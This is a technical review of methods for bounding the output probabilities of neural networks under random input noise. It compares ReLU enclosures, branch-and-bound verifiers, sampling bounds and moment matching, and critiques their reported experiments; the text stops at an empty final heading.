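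Each region also has to be divided into simplices, which gets harder with every added input. A square needs two triangles. The simplest way of dividing an n-dimensional cube uses one simplex for each ordering of the coordinates, which is n! in total: 120 for five inputs and 3.6 million for ten. Better divisions exist, but a simplex whose corners are all corners of the unit cube has a volume of at most

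(n+1)^((n+1)/2) / (2ⁿ·n!).

A ten-dimensional cube therefore needs at least 6,900 such simplices, and a twenty-dimensional one needs 33 billion. The program has to repeat this work for each region that the threshold cuts.

Bounding the density can be just as demanding with constant bounds on small pieces of the box. Suppose one input has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, well inside the interval [0, 1]. With pieces of width h, the integrals of φ_up and φ_low differ by h times the density's total rise and fall, or about 8h. Keeping this difference to 0.01 takes 800 pieces. With five independent inputs, the same limit requires about 4,000 pieces per input, or about 10¹⁸ cells in total. Polynomials of higher degree need far fewer pieces, but they require a proof that they stay on the correct side of the density.

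### What the hardness results mean

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the inputs on which a network violates a safety property is #P-complete. #P is the class of counting problems in which each solution is easy to check. A #P-complete problem is one of the hardest in #P, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others.

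Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must be true. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three values in a clause, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. With m clauses, the sum of these terms equals m only if the formula is true. Counting the inputs with output m therefore counts the ways to make the formula true, which is a standard #P-complete problem.

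The proof relies on inputs being 0 or 1. With continuous inputs, the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would also satisfy a clause. Passing each input through a steep ramp, built from two ReLUs, that rises from 0 to 1 near the midpoint fixes this. If the inputs are uniform and the ramps are steep enough, multiplying the probability of output m by 2ⁿ and rounding gives the exact count. Computing a ReLU network's cdf exactly is therefore #P-hard for continuous inputs as well.

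However, this argument requires knowing the probability to within about 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 inputs. A safety engineer might only need an accuracy of 0.01, which sampling provides with high confidence however many inputs there are. The argument doesn't rule out a fast method that gives guaranteed bounds 0.02 apart.

Wang and colleagues studied the range of a network's output instead. When all inputs and the output lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find both ends of that range to within δ, the accuracy that interval universal approximation guarantees, for any δ below 1/2. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all networks unless P = NP. For δ ≥ 1/2 the task is trivial, because 1/2 always works as an estimate of both ends. The hardness proof encodes a logical formula as a network whose largest output is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true,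 and at most 1/2 − δ if none does.

This explains why the method's first step uses interval arithmetic instead of computing the exact range. The hardness of finding the range matters less for probabilities. If only one of the 2⁵⁰ assignments of 50 variables makes the formula true, that assignment changes the range completely but hardly changes the cdf.

Both proofs also rely on the number of inputs growing. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, w^(nL) is a polynomial in the width, and so is the exact calculation's running time for a density of fixed complexity, although the exponent can be large. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that for several verification problems, the worst-case running time of simple enumeration scales essentially as well as possible with the number of inputs.

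None of these theorems determines how long the calculation takes for a particular network, and Boetius and colleagues likewise note that #P-hardness doesn't settle which problems are solvable in practice. One exact method can also be slow on a network that another handles easily. The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues repeatedly halves the input box until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, and with five inputs it hit a 24-hour limit. But a two-input network of that size has at most 529² = 279,841 linear regions, with a typical estimate of about 2,000, which edge splitting can handle easily.

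## What the experiments on small networks measured

Kofnov and colleagues computed cdf bounds for 262 noisy test cases from three small public datasets, Diabetes, Iris and Wine. They compared the bounds with two estimates of the same cdf. One came from Monte Carlo simulation, which ran the network on 100 million random inputs. The other came from Krapf and colleagues' Piecewise Linear Transformation (PLT) method.

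The preprint reports the average gap between the bounds, which was below 0.08 in every setting, and the number of estimates that fell outside the bounds. The second measure is harder to interpret because even a correct method can produce a high count.

### Networks and noise

The Diabetes network predicts the progression of a patient's disease from ten features, such as age, sex and blood pressure. It has three layers of 32, 16 and 8 ReLU neurons and one linear output. For each of 73 test patients, Kofnov and colleagues picked one feature at random and added Gaussian noise to it. The noise had the same standard deviation as the feature itself had across the test patients. (They describe these 73 patients as 30% of the data, but the public dataset has 442 patients, so 30% would be about 133.)

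This is much more noise than a typical measuring instrument adds. Sex can also be randomly chosen, but it takes only two values in the dataset, so Gaussian noise makes little sense for it.

For Iris and Wine, they reused the trained networks, test sets and input distributions of Krapf and colleagues, who had created the uncertainty as follows:

1. They selected the features that mattered most to the network's output.
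2. They marked each value of these features as uncertain with a fixed probability, either 25% or 50%.
3. They treated the uncertain values as missing and used MICE, a standard statistical method, to generate many plausible replacements from the rest of the data.
4. They placed a small Gaussian around each replacement and averaged these Gaussians to get a smooth density.

Each test case has one, two or three uncertain features. The density for each case is an average of 50 Gaussians, one per replacement, so it can have several peaks.

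All other features keep their recorded values, so they only change the biases in the network's first layer. The Wine network has 13 inputs, but the calculation has at most three dimensions. The method is therefore useful for networks with more inputs than its limit suggests, provided that only a few of those inputs are noisy.

### How PLT estimates a distribution

PLT also uses the linear regions of a ReLU network. It divides each region into small simplices and replaces the input density on each simplex with the average of its values at the corners. Multiplying this average by the simplex's volume gives the simplex's approximate probability. PLT then runs the network on the centre of the simplex and adds the whole probability to the histogram bin that contains the output.

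Suppose a network returns its single input unchanged, the input is uniform on [0, 1], and PLT uses three equal pieces and two output bins that meet at 0.5. The middle piece runs from 1/3 to 2/3, but PLT puts all of its probability into one bin. It therefore estimates F(0.5) as either 1/3 or 2/3, although the true value is 1/2. Kofnov's method would cut the middle piece at 0.5 and count only the part below, which gives exactly 1/2.

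PLT's error shrinks as the pieces and bins get smaller. Krapf and colleagues prove that PLT converges to the true output distribution and that the network doesn't amplify errors in the input density. However, PLT returns a single estimate, which may be too high or too low. Kofnov and colleagues object that a user who doesn't know the output distribution can't easily tell when the grid is fine enough.

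Krapf and colleagues tested PLT on 13 datasets with two levels of uncertainty each. They compared its output distribution with one from a Monte Carlo simulation, doubling the number of samples until the simulated distribution stopped changing noticeably. They measured the difference as the L1 distance, the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities. PLT had the smallest distance in all 26 settings, ranging from 0.012 to 0.304. For Iris with 25% uncertainty, its distance was 0.023, compared with 0.564 for the best of three rival methods.

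Some of the results for the competing methods look wrong. The L1 distance between two probability densities can't exceed 2, but the paper gives values of up to 22.9 for the unscented transform, a method that estimates the output's mean and variance from a few chosen inputs. Its estimated densities evidently weren't normalised, so the size of PLT's advantage over this method means little. PLT's distances are all within the possible range.

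The probabilities that two distributions assign to any event differ by at most half the L1 distance between them. On Iris and Wine, PLT's L1 distances from the reference were between 0.023 and 0.043, so its cdf was within about 0.022 of the reference. This can be usefully compared with the results of Kofnov and colleagues, in which PLT often falls outside the bounds.

### Gaps and counts

The table lists some of Kofnov and colleagues' results, including the narrowest and widest average gaps for Iris and Wine. The average gap is the mean of U(y) − L(y) over a grid of output values. The last two columns count the grid points where an estimate was below L or above U.

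| Dataset and share of uncertain values | Noisy inputs | Test cases | Mean gap (standard deviation) | Grid points | Monte Carlo outside: mean (median) | PLT outside: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 | 73 | 0.013 (0.005) | 20 | 7 (7) | 18 (19) |
| Iris, 25% | 1 | 25 | 0.010 (0.016) | 8,000 | 1,093 (1,080) | 1,604 (2,148) |
| Iris, 50% | 1 | 20 | 0.055 (0.077) | 8,000 | 305 (30) | 500 (4) |
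| Iris, 50% | 3 | 8 | 0.069 (0.108) | 8,000 | 779 (599) | 1,150 (1,000) |
| Wine, 25% | 3 | 2 | 0.00008 (0.000) | 8,000 | 1,324 (1,324) | 2,516 (2,516) |
| Wine, 50% | 1 | 27 | 0.076 (0.109) | 8,000 | 757 (273) | 1,027 (45) |

An average gap of 0.013 would be small enough for many purposes. An engineer might learn, for example, that a probability lies between 0.920 and 0.933. But the gaps vary widely. In nearly all the Iris and Wine settings, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which is only possible if some gaps are far above average. For Wine with 50% uncertainty and one noisy input, the mean and standard deviation imply that the bounds are at least 0.22 apart somewhere.

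Adding noisy inputs didn't consistently widen the gap between the bounds. The widest average gap occurred with one noisy input and the narrowest with three, although the narrowest comes from only two test cases. The share of uncertain values made a clearer difference. With one noisy input, raising that share from 25% to 50% widened the average gap from 0.010 to 0.055 for Iris and from 0.020 to 0.076 for Wine. The preprint doesn't explain why. MICE had less information at 50%, which may have produced densities that are harder to bound, but the number of pieces used for each density could also matter.

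In principle, most of these gaps could be almost zero. When only one input is noisy, the values of that input that keep a ReLU network's output at or below y form a few intervals. The standard normal cdf gives the probability of each interval to within rounding error, whether the noise distribution is a single Gaussian or an average of 50. This method covers 177 of the 262 cases. It would also have been a better reference than Monte Carlo simulation because it has no sampling error.

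Kofnov and colleagues instead bounded the Gaussian density by constants on small pieces, as their general method requires. With pieces a sixtieth of a standard deviation wide, the integrals of the upper and lower density bounds would differ by 0.013, the average gap for Diabetes. Pieces a tenth as wide would reduce the difference to 0.0013, so the reported gap depends mainly on how much computation they used.

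### Why valid bounds exclude so many estimates

An estimate can fall outside the bounds even when its error is tiny. Kofnov and colleagues explain that this happens because their bounds are very tight where the cdf is flat.

For a ReLU network, the Monte Carlo estimate falls outside the cdf bounds mainly where F(y) is close to 0. Only the density bounds contribute to the gap between the cdf bounds, and they contribute more as y increases because more of the input box counts towards the probability. If the density bounds are 1% below and 1% above the true density and F(y) = 0.5, the cdf bounds are 0.495 and 0.505. With 100 million samples, the standard error of the Monte Carlo estimate is 0.00005, so the estimate will practically never fall outside these bounds.

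At an output value where F(y) = 10⁻⁶, the bounds are 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. On average, 100 of the 100 million samples fall at or below y, but the number typically varies by about 10. The estimate is inside the bounds only if that number is 99, 100 or 101, so it falls outside about 88% of the time, even though its typical error is only one ten-millionth.

Further into the tail, the estimate is almost always outside the bounds. If F(y) = 10⁻¹⁰, there is a 99% chance that no sample falls at or below y. The estimate is then 0, which is below the positive lower bound.

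The count therefore depends heavily on the range of the grid. Suppose the output has a standard normal distribution, the density bounds are again within 1%, and the input box is wide enough to include the far tails. With 20 equally spaced grid points from −5 to 5, about 2.5 Monte Carlo estimates would fall outside the bounds on average. Spreading the 20 points from −10 to 10 raises this to about 6, even though the bounds and samples are just as accurate. The 7 out of 20 for Diabetes could therefore come entirely from sampling error in the tails.

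Tighter bounds also exclude more estimates. Among the eleven Iris and Wine settings, the three with the tightest bounds have the highest average Monte Carlo counts, and the four with the widest bounds have the lowest. A rising count can therefore be a sign that the bounds are improving.

The same caution applies to PLT. For Diabetes, 18 of 20 PLT estimates were outside the bounds, but Kofnov and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse grid can make PLT inaccurate where the density changes quickly. Averages also make PLT look worse than it was in many cases. For Iris with 50% uncertainty and one noisy input, PLT's mean was 500 points but its median was 4, compared with a median of 30 for Monte Carlo. PLT also had the lower median in two of the Wine settings. A few difficult cases seem to account for most of its errors there.

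### How far outside is too far

The distance of an estimate from the bounds would be much more informative than the count. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that a cdf estimated from n independent samples is more than e away from the true cdf anywhere is at most

2·exp(−2ne²).

Setting this probability bound to 0.05 and n to 100 million gives e = 0.00014, so in at least 95% of such simulations the whole estimated cdf is within 0.00014 of the true one. The number of grid points doesn't matter, because the inequality covers all output values at once. Covering all 262 test cases together with 95% confidence raises e to only 0.00022.

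If the bounds are valid, the true cdf lies between them, so a Monte Carlo estimate can't fall outside them by more than its own error. An estimate 0.0001 above the upper bound U is unremarkable, but one 0.001 above U would be strong evidence of a mistake, perhaps a bug in the integration or a mismatch between the distribution that was sampled and the one that was bounded.

Kofnov and colleagues attribute the Monte Carlo points outside their bounds to random error. This is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it, because a point 0.0001 outside the bounds counts the same as one 0.01 outside. Reporting the largest distance outside the bounds for each dataset would have made this a demanding test of the software. Their check on a ReLU network for Iris, where the calculated and sampled curves coincided, is better evidence that the software works.

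One possible source of mismatch is the Gaussian noise outside the input box. If the samples included this noise and the bounds didn't, the two cdfs could differ by as much as its probability. If the box extends three standard deviations on either side of the mean, that probability is 0.0027 for one input, about 20 times the sampling error of 0.00014, and 0.0081 for three independent noisy inputs.

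If the box extends four standard deviations in each direction, truncation removes only 0.00006 of the probability for one input. The box has to extend about 3.8 standard deviations in each direction for truncation to matter less than the sampling error. The preprint does not give the size of the boxes used in the experiments or how the samples were truncated, if they were. Truncation would matter most in the tails, where the bounds are tightest and a tiny mismatch puts an estimate outside them.

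### Bounds compared with sampling

Kofnov and colleagues also cite these results as evidence that sampling can need a massive number of runs to match their accuracy. For ordinary probabilities, most of their results suggest the opposite. The same inequality shows how many samples would give a 95% confidence band as narrow as the average gap:

- **Diabetes** (gap 0.013): about 41,000 samples
- **Wine, 50%, one noisy input** (gap 0.076): about 1,300 samples
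- **Wine, 25%, three noisy inputs** (gap 0.00008): about 1.2 billion samples

Running a network with 56 hidden neurons 41,000 times takes very little computation. For Diabetes, about 160,000 samples would be enough even to limit the chance of a false band to one in a million. The bounds have the advantage of holding with certainty, but sampling wasn't less accurate in most of these experiments. Only the last setting, which has two test cases, supports the claim that it was.

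The claim is much stronger for rare events. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 1% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 38 billion samples with ordinary sampling. For a ReLU network, density bounds within 1% everywhere give the same relative accuracy with certainty. Safety engineers often care about such small probabilities, so the ratio of U to L in the tails would have been more useful to report than the average gap over the whole grid. The input box would then also have to be large enough that the probability outside it is well below 10⁻⁶.

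### Smooth activations and more inputs

These results come from ReLU networks. Kofnov and colleagues state this for Diabetes, and Krapf and colleagues trained ReLU networks for all their datasets because PLT requires piecewise linear activations. A ReLU network is its own upper and lower ReLU network, so the whole gap comes from bounding the input density. The comparison therefore tests the density bounds and the integration, but not the enclosure of smooth networks, which is the method's main novelty.

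The evidence for smooth activations consists of plots. Besides those of the tanh network for Iris, the conference slides of Kofnov and colleagues show bounds on a network's output that tighten, as expected, as the number of subsegments increases from 4 to 12, 24 and 48. Neither example includes a measured probability gap. A more complete test would take a tanh network of known size, compute L and U with increasing numbers of segments, and record the gap and the running time. It would show how much of the gap comes from the activation functions and how much from the density. The preprint gives no running times for the ReLU networks either.

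All the networks in the preprint's experiments are fully connected, although the theory also covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A press release from TU Wien, the researchers' university, gives the example of a network that has to recognise an animal in a picture despite a different camera or changed lighting. Such changes affect thousands of pixels, while the experiments have at most three noisy inputs.

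The small Diabetes network could be easy or practically impossible to analyse, depending on how many of its input features are noisy. The number of linear regions is roughly Nⁿ/n! for N hidden neurons and n noisy features. With 56 hidden neurons, that gives 56 regions for one noisy feature, about 29,000 for three, and about 84 billion for all ten.

Daniel Kapla, one of the researchers, told TU Wien that the team had shown rigorous error quantification to be possible for small networks, but that analysing a system like ChatGPT would take "an unimaginable amount of computing power". The preprint by Kofnov and colleagues lists faster algorithms for larger networks as future work.

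## Other ways to obtain the same probabilities

Building ReLU networks and listing their linear regions is only one way to bound an output probability. Other methods have handled much larger networks, but only some of them give bounds that hold with certainty. Others give statements that hold with a given confidence, or estimates with no usable limit on the error.

### Dividing the input space

Cutting the toy neuron's square into four quarters, which put the probability of respecting the limit between 0.75 and 1, was the first round of an algorithm called branch and bound. Boetius and colleagues use this algorithm in their tool PV, short for probabilistic verification:

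1. Pick the undecided boxes with the largest probability, starting with the whole input space.
2. Compute a range for the output on each box, usually with CROWN.
3. If the whole range respects the limit, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If the whole range violates it, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1.
4. Split the remaining boxes in two and repeat.

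In the toy example, only one quarter was undecided. Cutting it into quarters again raises the lower bound to 0.875. Two of the new boxes are still undecided, and cutting those into quarters gives a lower bound of 0.906 and an upper bound of 0.985. The true value is 0.9375. The bounds are valid after every round, so the user can stop at any time.

The algorithm works for tanh networks because step 2 only requires a valid range for the output, so nothing has to be piecewise linear. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge if these ranges shrink to a point as the boxes do and the output has zero probability of equaling the limit exactly. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both produce ranges that shrink this way. Their proof doesn't cover the splitting rule that worked best in their experiments, but it covers a variant that performed about as well.

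PV also has fewer restrictions on the input space. It can split an unbounded input at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, leaving a last box with very little probability, so Gaussian noise doesn't have to be cut off. Inputs can be integers or categories too, so PV could treat a patient's sex as a variable with two values. However, the ReLU enclosure accepts more general densities, while PV needs a formula for the probability of any box. Such formulas exist for independent inputs with known cdfs, for mixtures of these, and for correlated Gaussians after adding one linear layer to the network.

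The number of boxes needed depends mainly on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With n inputs and boxes of side h, a typical boundary crosses on the order of 1/hⁿ⁻¹ boxes, whose total volume is on the order of h. Leaving 1% of the volume undecided therefore takes roughly 100 boxes for two inputs and 100 million for five. A short boundary, or one in an improbable part of the input space, requires far fewer boxes.

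### Results on aircraft and census data

For ACAS Xu, Boetius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Converse and colleagues. They chose 25 reference inputs, varied two of the five input variables by up to 5% of their range, and bounded the probability of each of the network's five possible advisories. PV took 21 seconds per problem on average, on a desktop computer without a GPU. Converse and colleagues had reported an average of 33 minutes on better hardware.

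The comparison is inexact. The code of the older tool, SpaceScanner, isn't public, so the 33 minutes come from the original paper, which probably used different reference inputs. These differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of more than 90. But the problem has only two varying inputs, which suits a method that splits boxes.

A second experiment varied all five inputs uniformly and bounded how often three of the networks violate a safety rule. The exact rates come from an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR. The gap is the difference between PV's upper and lower bounds, in percentage points.

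| Network | Exact rate (time) | PV's gap after 10 seconds | Gap after 1 minute | PV's bounds after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 2.75 | 1.65 | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 3.31 | 1.55 | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 3.23 | 1.55 | 1.97% to 2.57% |

PV also did well against a sampling-based tool, ε-ProVe. For network 4,3, ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to find an upper bound of 3.61% with 99.9% confidence, while PV had a guaranteed upper bound of 2.26% after a minute. However, running the network on random inputs would be much faster than either. About 5,500 runs would estimate this rate as precisely as PV did in an hour, though with 95% confidence rather than PV's certainty.

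To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues created MiniACSIncome, a set of problems based on US census data. A network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and PV checks whether it treats women and men similarly enough. The problems have one to eight input variables, all discrete. With a network of ten neurons, PV solved each problem with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes, but it failed to solve the eight-variable problem, which has 2.4 billion possible inputs, within an hour.

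With four variables, PV's running time hardly changed with network size, up to 10,000 neurons. If the inputs were continuous, the estimate Nⁿ/n! would give a network of that size about 400 trillion linear regions, far too many to list. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no more accurate on this dataset and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries. The running time could grow much more on a task that needs a large network.

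### Choosing better boxes

Li and colleagues try to place the cuts along the safety boundary. They run the network on random inputs, keep mostly those with outputs near the limit, and fit a regression tree, which divides the space into boxes with similar outputs. CROWN then checks each box. The boxes it can decide are the "probabilistic hulls" of the paper's title. An unlucky sample leads to worse cuts and looser bounds, but the bounds are still valid because the proof doesn't use the samples.

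On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the new method's final bounds were 0.015 to 0.076 apart, after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an older method for ReLU networks, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took longer on every network, but it ran on a CPU while the new method used a GPU.

ProbStar's upper bound was nevertheless at least as good on all nine networks. When two methods are sound, the true probability lies in both intervals, so it must lie in their overlap. For network 2-2, the intervals are 0.924 to 0.992 and 0.892 to 0.981, which overlap from 0.924 to 0.981. Bounds from upper and lower ReLU networks could be combined with other sound bounds in the same way.

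Li and colleagues also report that ordinary branch and bound ran out of time after two hours on all nine networks. This result understates the method's performance. Their version always cuts the longest side of a box, a simpler rule than PV's. They recorded only the timeouts, although the method must have had valid bounds by then.

With more inputs, the results were mixed. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the gap between the bounds was 0.08 in the best of four cases and 0.65 in the worst. Bounds 0.65 apart are of little use, though ProbStar's gap was even larger in each case.

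The most relevant experiment for smooth networks used nine tanh networks trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks. Li and colleagues obtained gaps of 0.014 to 0.078 in 1 to 22 minutes. Simple branch and bound left gaps of 0.016 to 0.232 and reached the 30-minute limit on seven of the nine networks. These results are stronger evidence for smooth activations than Kofnov and colleagues' plots.

### One probability or a whole cdf

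PV and the probabilistic hulls start from a stated property, but boxes can also give bounds on a whole cdf if one keeps the output range [l, u] that CROWN computed for each box:

- L(y) is the total probability of all boxes with u ≤ y.
- U(y) is the total probability of all boxes with l ≤ y.

With the four quarters of the toy example, this gives 0.5 ≤ F(0.5) ≤ 1, and the true value is 0.75. But PV refines boxes only near the limit it is checking, so the bounds at other limits can stay very loose; tight bounds at every limit require small boxes everywhere.

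The ReLU enclosure needs fewer pieces than a division into boxes to reach the same accuracy. If the network's slope and curvature are around 1, its output varies by about h on a box of side h, while an affine function can approximate it there to within about h². An accuracy of 0.01 then takes about 100 boxes along each input, but about 10 linear regions. With five inputs, that is about 10 billion boxes compared with about 100,000 regions.

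Branch and bound therefore seems better if an engineer knows the limit in advance, and the enclosure if the engineer needs to check many limits or find quantiles.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Boxes become impractical for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Weng, Chen and colleagues introduced an alternative called PROVEN in 2019. It bounds the network above and below with CROWN-style affine functions over the whole input region, then bounds the probability that each function satisfies the limit. This is much easier than finding that probability for the network itself.

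PROVEN's probability refers to the random input. A result of 95% means that the network stays within the limit for at least 95% of the noise, not that the calculation has a 5% chance of being wrong. The bound is sound, but PROVEN has no way to tighten it if it is too loose.

For example, consider the network from the exact calculation,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 0.5),

with uniform inputs on the unit square. The second ReLU lies between 0 and x₂/2, so f lies between x₁ and x₁ + x₂. The probability that f is at most 1 is therefore between 0.5 and 1. The exact value is 0.75.

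*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) tightens such bounds by splitting on neurons. Here, one split on the second neuron is enough, because f is affine both where that neuron is off and where it is on. Each case contributes exactly 3/8, for a total probability of 0.75. Boxes cannot give the exact answer, because the safety boundary is diagonal.

In deeper layers, the condition that a neuron is on is no longer linear in the input, so BaB-prob bounds that condition with affine functions as well. It keeps splitting the case with the largest gap until the bounds show whether the total probability is above or below a required threshold. At worst it has to fix the state of every neuron in every case, which amounts to listing the linear regions, but it often stops long before that. Wang and Tsiotras prove completeness only for ReLU networks and note that the proof extends to other piecewise linear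 activations. The method can run on tanh networks, but splitting a tanh neuron at 0 doesn't make it linear.

The experiments tested whether image classifiers under Gaussian noise score the correct label above one random wrong label with a probability of at least 95%. The table lists the share of 30 images for which each method reached an answer within two minutes. BaB-prob has two rules for choosing neurons, and the table uses the better one for each network.

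| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |

PV can solve more problems than BaB-prob when the network has few inputs. On ACAS Xu, PV solved 92% of the problems and BaB-prob 48%. But on a language benchmark with 30 inputs, BaB-prob solved more than 99% and PV 42%. PV may have been at a disadvantage in these tests because it was designed for large parallel batches but processed only four or eight boxes at a time in most of them. On networks from Collins that estimate remaining useful life, as in the bearing example, every method solved more than 90% of the problems.

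Although a CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 inputs, the image results are less impressive than they seem because the noise was very small. Wang and Tsiotras chose the noise so that 99.7% of it falls within a ball of radius 0.01. If the radius is Euclidean and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation per pixel is about 0.00017, less than a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. But in the Diabetes experiment of Kofnov and colleagues, the noise was as large as the natural variation between patients.

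BaB-prob is sound in theory, but its experimental results hold only with some level of confidence. The probability of each case is slow to calculate when the noise is high-dimensional, so the experiments estimated it from 100,000 samples. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems. These confidence levels are probably slightly too high, because the algorithm repeatedly checks whether it can stop and the formula doesn't correct for the repeated checks.

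It is also unclear what the method gains over sampling if it relies on samples anyway. If a network keeps the correct label on 97% of 11,500 random noisy inputs, Hoeffding's inequality already shows with 99.99% confidence that the true probability is at least 95%.

### How many samples without a failure

Suppose an engineer runs a network on n independent random inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure probability were p or more, the chance of such a clean record would be at most

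(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. So 3,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, and three million give the same confidence that it is below one in a million. For 99.99% confidence, n rises to about 9.2/p.

The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, the size of the network or its activation functions, but it holds only if no run fails. If the engineer decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, the chance of passing is about e^(−pn)(1 + pn), and 95% confidence takes about 4.7/p runs. Adding runs after a failure until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the confidence level.

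The 95% describes the procedure. If 100 networks each had a failure probability of exactly 0.001, about five would still pass the 3,000-run test.

### Sampling inside a verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with CROWN-style bounds. CROWN requires a range for every neuron, and the ranges from interval arithmetic are often too wide. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, instead runs the network on random inputs from the region and uses the smallest and largest values at each neuron as its range.

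In an example from the PT-LiRPA paper, a small network has a true output range of −33 to 18.9. CROWN gives −42 to 24.3. PT-LiRPA, using ranges estimated from 10,000 samples, gives −34.4 to 24.2, so almost all of the improvement over CROWN is at the lower end. On image classifiers, the paper reports certifying noise up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN can, with at least 99% confidence.

PT-LiRPA's basic guarantee is weaker than PROVEN's. It holds with a chosen confidence ψ and only for a fraction R of the inputs in the region, and the rest may violate the bound by any amount. This may be acceptable for random noise, but an attacker would look for those inputs. For a single output, plain sampling gives a similar guarantee more directly. With 95% confidence, the smallest of 3/p sampled outputs is a lower bound for all but a fraction p of the inputs.

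The number of samples for one neuron is

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R,

which is the zero-failure count with R = 1 − p. This is correct for one end of the range. For both ends together, the count should be the one that allows a single failure, about 4.7/p. With only 3/p samples, the actual confidence is about 80% instead of 95%. This is easy to fix with more samples. A guarantee for all neurons at once is much more expensive. For 1,000 neurons, R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, the formula of Marzari and colleagues gives about 11.5 million samples per neuron.

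To cover every input, the method extends each range beyond the most extreme sample. It chooses the size of the extension using extreme value theory, which predicts unseen extremes from the spacing of the largest or smallest observed values. This assumes that the tail of the distribution has a certain limiting shape, which the method must estimate from the same samples. If a neuron has an unusually large value on one billionth of the region, 10,000 samples will miss it with a probability of 99.999%, and the other values may not reveal it. The stronger guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that sampling alone cannot verify.

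### Passing means and covariances through the layers

Moment matching starts with a Gaussian input, calculates the mean and covariance of the first layer's outputs, and treats those outputs as if they were Gaussian too. It repeats this for each layer, without using boxes or samples. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) derives exact formulas for the mean and covariance of a layer with ReLU, GELU, sine or either of two other activations, but not tanh.

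Exact moments don't guarantee accurate probabilities. If z is a standard Gaussian, ReLU(z) has a mean of 0.399 and a standard deviation of 0.584. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has a probability of 0.247 of being at or below 0. The true probability for ReLU(z) is 0.5, because ReLU maps every negative z to 0.

Errors can also grow in later layers. Kuang and Lin describe a network whose hidden value is either 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2. Moment matching replaces it with a Gaussian of mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The next neuron is active only when the hidden value exceeds 3, which never happens in the real network, but the Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. Multiplying the neuron's output by a large weight can make the error arbitrarily large.

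Kuang and Lin prove a bound on the error, which they measure as the largest difference between the averages of h(Y) under the true and approximate distributions, where h can be any function whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size. For smooth activations, halving the standard deviation of the input noise makes this bound about 16 times smaller. For the simpler method of replacing the network with its tangent, the reduction is generally only fourfold.

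The theorem gives a rate without explicit constants, so it doesn't limit the error for a particular network. It also doesn't bound the cdf, because F(y) is the average of a step function, which isn't smooth. One could replace the step with a smooth ramp of width w, but its fourth derivative is on the order of 1/w⁴. The ramp must also be much narrower than the output's spread, which shrinks in proportion to the noise. The factor 1/w⁴ then cancels the whole improvement, so this approach doesn't give a useful cdf bound.

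Moment matching does give guaranteed bounds in one case, networks with a single hidden layer, because the mean and variance it computes for them are exact. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution's probability lies k or more standard deviations above its mean. For k = 3, this limit is 10%. The Gaussian approximation gives 0.13%, but that figure is not guaranteed.

The experiments mostly measure how accurate the mean and covariance are. On random networks with large input variance, the median error (KL divergence) was tens to thousands of times smaller than with common alternatives. This error was measured against a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, so it doesn't show how accurate the tail probabilities are.

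The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, works on a related idea called mechanistic estimation, which deduces a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of running the network on samples. Its 2026 estimates are for wide networks with random weights, whose averages are easier to predict. Suppose each layer has w ReLU neurons and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/w. If the squared outputs of one layer average q, the weighted sums in the next layer have a variance of about 2q. ReLU halves the average square of these sums, so the next layer's squared outputs also average about q. The input alone is therefore enough to predict this average at any depth.

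Kuang and Lin mention concurrent research that treats the problem as a goal for mechanistic understanding of networks, to help estimate risk in AI safety. Accuracy on random weights doesn't yet provide an error bound for a trained network. Training makes the weights depend on each other, and those dependencies may cause rare failures.

### No direct test against the ReLU enclosure

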